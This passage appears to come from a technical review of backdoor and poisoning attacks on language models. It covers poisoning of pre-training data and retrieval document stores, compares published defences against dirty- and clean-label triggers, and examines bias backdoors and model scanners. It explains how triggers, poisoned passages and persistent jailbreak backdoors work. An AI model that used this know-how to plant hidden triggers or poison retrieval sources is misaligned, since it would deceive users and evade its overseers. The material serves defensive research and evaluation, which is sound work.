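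The pre-training study has the steepest increase with model size. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of clean text and poison, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest had 25. This difference may matter, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* finds that sensitivity to poison changes as training progresses. In a smaller set of runs with the rare-string trigger, each model trained on a corpus suited to its size and on the same 50,000 poisoned documents. After all the training stages, the any-of-32 rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each rate comes from a single run, so these results don't refute the main trend, but they make it risky to extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger.

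### Poisoning a document store instead of training data

Many systems search a collection of documents for each question and give the most relevant passages to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add text to the collection can attack such a system without influencing training. The system may use the poisoned text as soon as it is indexed, but the attack affects only questions for which the system retrieves that text. Deleting the text ends the attack, whereas a backdoor in the model's weights remains after the poisoned training data is deleted.

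Such an attack works only if the search selects the attacker's text and the model then bases its answer on that text rather than on any correct passages. The share of poisoned documents in the whole collection matters less than how many good passages the search could return for the same question.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets. Seven attacks try to produce a particular false answer, three try to make the system refuse selected questions, and three try to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. The researchers also made two expanded versions of each dataset by adding more passages with the correct answer. The system gave GPT-4o-mini the five most relevant passages, and the same model judged the results. These are the success rates of five attacks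 on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Goal | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | false answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection (white-box) | false answer | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | false answer | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | false answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| AgentPoison | refusal after a trigger | 99% | 5% | 3% |

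In the original dataset, the search usually found only one correct passage, so the poisoned text had little competition. In the expanded versions it found more, and these often ranked above the poisoned text or outweighed it. CorruptRAG-AK held up best. (The paper's introduction names CorruptRAG-AS instead, but the results show that attack's success rate falling to zero.) CorruptRAG-AK's advantage comes from how strongly its text influences the model's answer, rather than how easily the search finds it. In the medium expansion, its retrieval score was slightly lower than PoisonedRAG's (0.40 compared with 0.48, out of 1), but it succeeded more than four times as often.

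Both kinds of dataset can be realistic. A widely discussed question has many correct pages, as in the expanded versions, while a question about a small company may have only one. An attacker can choose a question like the second, so the lower scores shouldn't reassure someone whose system has few pages on a topic.

The attacks were less successful when Zhang and colleagues split a question over several turns, because the system rewrote the final question before searching and the poisons matched the new wording less closely. A benchmark that uses only single questions may therefore overstate the risk to a chatbot.

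Some of the original results were hard to reproduce. PoisonedRAG scored lower than in its own paper, which used PaLM 2, a model Google has since withdrawn. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, scored 0% on all five original datasets, although the researchers say they reproduced it faithfully. Image researchers can usually retrain an old network to check a result, but nobody outside the company can rerun a test on a closed model that has been withdrawn. Comparisons that need to last should therefore include at least one model with downloadable weights.

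## Comparing backdoor defences for language models

A defender can search for an image trigger by changing pixels a little at a time, as Neural Cleanse does. This doesn't work with text because words can't be changed gradually, so most defences for language models work on the numbers inside the model or on the words it writes.

### What four defences assume

BEEAR relies on the observation that different triggers shift a model's internal representation of a prompt in roughly the same direction. The defender looks for a shift that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then fine-tunes the model to behave safely with that shift applied. This doesn't require finding the trigger, but the defender must know what kind of behaviour to suppress. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, consider it more realistic to assume that the defender knows nothing about the attacker's target.

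CROW assumes that a model's representation of ordinary text changes smoothly from one layer to the next, and that a trigger disrupts this. The defender makes small changes to the model's inputs that exaggerate the disruption, then fine-tunes the model to keep the transitions smooth.

RepGuard tries to separate the internal features that carry a backdoor from those the model needs for its task. It assumes that the two are mixed but can be separated.

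DeCE, originally designed for models that write code, changes how training measures error. Ordinary training pushes a model hard to fit every example, including odd ones. DeCE limits that pressure, on the assumption that models learn backdoors by overfitting to the poisoned examples. Because DeCE works during training, it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, whereas BEEAR and CROW can repair one.

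### Two labelling methods, two opposite rankings

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested all four defences on three models. (This is not the Zeng group that developed MetaSift.) The tasks were sorting news articles by topic (AG News), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and refusing harmful requests (LLM-LAT). The trigger was a rare word, a natural phrase or a sentence style.

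Each attack had a dirty-label and a clean-label version. For example, to make a model classify negative reviews as positive, the dirty-label version adds the trigger to negative reviews and relabels them as positive, while the clean-label version adds it to reviews that really are positive.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence, averaged over the three tasks and three triggers:

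| | Llama-3.1-8B, dirty | Llama-3.1-8B, clean | Gemma-2-9B, dirty | Gemma-2-9B, clean | Qwen2.5-7B, dirty | Qwen2.5-7B, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEEAR | 17% | 90% | 14% | 88% | 11% | 86% |
| CROW | 16% | 91% | 13% | 89% | 10% | 86% |
| RepGuard | 92% | 31% | 90% | 27% | 87% | 22% |
| DeCE | 60% | 63% | 56% | 61% | 52% | 58% |

(These averages come from the paper's individual results. A few of the averages it prints for Gemma and Qwen are 1 or 2 points lower.)

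In a test with only dirty-label attacks, CROW would rank first, almost tied with BEEAR, followed by DeCE and RepGuard, but with only clean-label attacks the order would reverse on all three models. BackdoorLLM's five data-poisoning attacks all replace the correct response with the attacker's, so a test using only those could easily fail to show RepGuard's strength and CROW's weakness against clean-label attacks.

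Averaging the two kinds of attack doesn't help much in comparing the defences. On Llama, the four average attack success rates are between 53% and 62%, even though three of the defences work well against one kind of attack and hardly at all against the other. If we rank the defences by their worse result instead, DeCE comes first, but 63% of attacks of the kind it handles worse still succeed.

The paper lists identical undefended success rates for all three models, which conflict with another of its tables. On Llama, that table gives an undefended success rate of 61% for the dirty-label attack with a rare word on harmful requests. With RepGuard, the same attack succeeded 80% of the time, so either the defence made the attack stronger or the figures come from different runs. This doesn't affect the main finding, because undefended attacks on the other two tasks succeeded about 92% of the time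 or more on every model.

More seriously, the paper gives no clean accuracy for the four defences, so some of the low attack success rates could come from damaged models. Two of the researchers also helped develop RepGuard, though they report its failures as plainly as those of the other defences.

### An explanation from the models' internal features

To find out why the results differ, Zeng and colleagues measured how strongly a clean model and a poisoned model each favoured the attacker's label over the correct one, with and without the trigger. For a dirty-label attack with a phrase trigger on Gemma, the total shift towards the attacker's label was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this, and poisoning alone accounted for almost nothing. The remaining 18.2, or 97% of the total, appeared only when the poisoned model was given the trigger.

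They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They sorted the features that contributed most to the shift into four types. Here is how active one example of each type was:

| Feature type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
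| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings and made up 47% of the features overall. In all 27 clean-label settings, mixed features were the largest group, at 46%, and interaction features made up 21%. This makes sense if a dirty-label trigger has to override the content of the text, which takes something like a separate switch. A clean-label trigger appears in training alongside genuine evidence for the same label, so the model can attach it to features it already uses.

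Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CROW work by removing a separate switch that activates the backdoor, so they fail when the backdoor shares features with ordinary processing. RepGuard and DeCE change the model's representations more broadly, which suits backdoors with shared features better but doesn't target the switch.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. "Mixed" is the category for any feature that fails the tests for the other three, so a large mixed group doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor and the ordinary task share features. A more direct test would track the same features before and after each defence.

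There is also an error somewhere in the paper's check of its cut-offs. A feature counts as an interaction feature only if its activity in the last column exceeds its activity in each of the other three by a set margin, so a stricter margin can only shrink that group. Yet on Llama, the group's share in dirty-label attacks grew from 38% with the loosest settings to 99% with the strictest. The difference between the two labelling methods was in the same direction at every setting, but its size is uncertain.

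### Resetting suspicious features

Zeng and colleagues' own defence, clamping, resets suspicious features while the model is in use. The defender compares each feature's average activity on incoming text with its average on a small clean sample, picks the features that differ most, and replaces their values with those from a reference model. The reference can be the public model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from, or a version fine-tuned on clean data.

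On Llama, clamping with the public model as the reference left an average ASR of 6% for dirty-label attacks and 7% for clean-label attacks. With the clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the averages were 4% and 5%. The highest ASRs across all three models were 28% and 15%, both for clean-label attacks on harmful requests, with a sentence style as the trigger. Clean accuracy was at most about 4 points lower than an unpoisoned model's.

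Clamping was the only one of the five defences that worked well against both kinds of attack, but the comparison favours it. For each attack, the researchers reported the lowest attack success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate, so they can't choose settings the same way.

The method also depends on how much of the incoming text contains the trigger. The interaction feature in the table rises from 0.4 to 14.1 when the poisoned model's input contains the trigger. If every incoming text contains it, the feature's average rises by 13.7 and is easy to spot, but if only one text in 1,000 does, the average rises by 0.01. A user who already has a clean fine-tuned model to use as the reference could also use that model instead of the poisoned one. Zeng and colleagues present clamping mainly as a test of their explanation,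 not as a finished defence, and say that it still needs testing on open-ended writing.

### Defences that stop forced refusals but not jailbreaks

BackdoorLLM tests seven defences on Llama-2-7B against two of its attack goals, jailbreaks and refusals of harmless instructions. One defence, which uses a language model to detect backdoored prompts, performed poorly on the refusal task. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks for the other six. For the undefended jailbreak rate, it uses the 84% from the benchmark's attack results because another figure, 96%, appears to be miscopied.

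| Defence | Forced refusal | Jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 38% | 84% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 82% | 83% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how the model picks words | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

Five of the six defences made almost no difference to jailbreaks. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training and so make jailbreaks easier. That could explain why fine-tuning doesn't help, but increases of 1 or 2 points are too small to conclude that any defence made jailbreaks easier.

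As the suspect model generates text, CleanGen compares its word probabilities with a reference model's. If the suspect model gives a word a far higher probability, CleanGen uses the reference model's word instead. This cut compliance with harmful requests that contained a trigger from 84% to 42%. The result is better than it looks, because an unpoisoned Llama-2-7B complied with 26% of these requests. The backdoor was therefore responsible for about 58 of the 84 percentage points, and CleanGen removed 42 of those 58.

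CleanGen's refusal score may be wrong, however. Its results for the five attacks range from 0.03 to 0.13, and a rate of 0.03% would require more than 3,000 test prompts. Several other entries in the same column, such as 29.5% and 3.5%, fit a test of 200 prompts. If CleanGen's figures are fractions mislabelled as percentages, its average is about 9%, and CROW did better on this task.

CROW's jailbreak results also conflict between studies. It left an ASR of 86% in BackdoorLLM, but only 12% to 17% in Zeng and colleagues' dirty-label tests with harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B. The models and attacks differed, and CROW's settings may have too, but no study has isolated the cause. Two of BackdoorLLM's researchers helped develop CROW, so a deliberately unfavourable test is unlikely.

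### Backdoors that bias a model's opinions

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) also tests CROW and CleanGen, but against a different kind of attacker, who builds the model and can poison anywhere from 5% to all of the fine-tuning data. The attacker tries to make Llama-2-7B speak positively or negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A judge model scores the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1.

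The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 on every topic, and the strongest negative backdoors raised this to between 0.5 and 0.6. CROW brought the scores closer to normal, but models attacked with VPI stayed clearly negative. CROW also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, CROW did well against dirty-label attacks, but clean accuracy was not reported, and the drop in MMLU scores makes that omission more worrying.

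CleanGen removed more of the bias with little loss on MMLU, but the user has to keep two models in memory. The test also gave it an ideal reference, the same Llama model before the attack. This is realistic for someone who downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known public model. CleanGen wouldn't help if the public model already had the backdoor, as could happen with poisoned pre-training data, because both models would then favour the attacker's words.

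The positive backdoors are a poor test of either defence because they barely worked. The most effective one lowered negativity only from 0.13 to 0.10. After CROW, some of these models were more negative than the original, so a user who applied CROW as a precaution could introduce a bias.

### Other triggers and other behaviours

The type of trigger can matter as much as the labels. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences on BERT, an older language model, used here to classify text. ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less natural, cut the ASR of rare-word triggers to between 7% and 19%. When the trigger was a whole sentence, a writing style or a sentence structure, the ASR was still between 71% and 97% because there was no single odd word to delete.

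Another defence, MuScleLoRA, had an average ASR of about 30%, but on news articles the ASR was 2% when the trigger was rare words, 3% when it was a writing style, and 97% or more when it was a whole sentence or a sentence structure. Zhang and colleagues' own defence had the lowest average, at 14%. New defences usually come first in the papers that introduce them. In *BackFlush* (2026), for example, the new method's two versions rank first or second on every measure in a comparison with seven earlier defences.

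How well a defence works also depends on where the attacker puts the backdoor. EmbedX changes the numbers that represent individual words before the model processes them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR, a detector called BEAT and two repair methods did not reliably detect or remove this backdoor. After the two repairs, ASR fell noticeably only in Qwen-4B. In Das and colleagues' tests, CROW reduced but did not eliminate the bias EmbedX had caused.

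A backdoor can also add a step to a model's reasoning without producing suspicious words, as BadChain does. Truong and Le argue that defences based on spotting odd words will miss this, because the added step reads like ordinary reasoning. Checking whether the reasoning supports the final answer doesn't help either, since the wrong answer follows from the added step.

### Scanners for downloaded models

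A user can scan a model for backdoors before deciding whether to use it, instead of repairing it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research on a scanner for models with downloadable weights. The scanner tries to get the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for text that recurs in them, and tests the recurring pieces as possible triggers. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's goal.

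According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but with so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, where the output varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested.

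Backdoors that respond to a topic may be harder to find, because no fixed text recurs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The check covered one model and only part of the scanner, but a single relevant text leaves little recurring material to find.

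Another scanner examines only the weights, without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), it recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but for none of the 16 backdoors designed to evade it.

### What a user can conclude without knowing the attack

A user who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which column of these tables applies, so a low ASR against published attacks is weak evidence that a defence has cleaned a particular model. Standard defences may also fail against backdoors designed to persist. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that such a backdoor still succeeded at least 96% of the time on one model after defences that nearly removed an ordinary backdoor.

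Defences with opposite weaknesses could be combined. If a user applied both CROW and RepGuard to Llama and neither interfered with the other, the worse of the two average attack success rates in Zeng and colleagues' test would fall from about 91% to about 31%, which is still high for a defended model. But Zeng and colleagues do not report testing this combination. Each defence changes the model, so one could partly reverse the other's effect, and any losses of accuracy could add up.

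Someone fine-tuning on outside data can check for wrong labels first, which should catch many dirty-label poisons, and then choose a defence that works against clean-label ones, which on these results means RepGuard rather than CROW. Someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model has no training data to check, but they can scan the model and, if they trust the original public version, run it with CleanGen. If they also have clean data for the task, they can avoid the suspect weights by fine-tuning the public version themselves.
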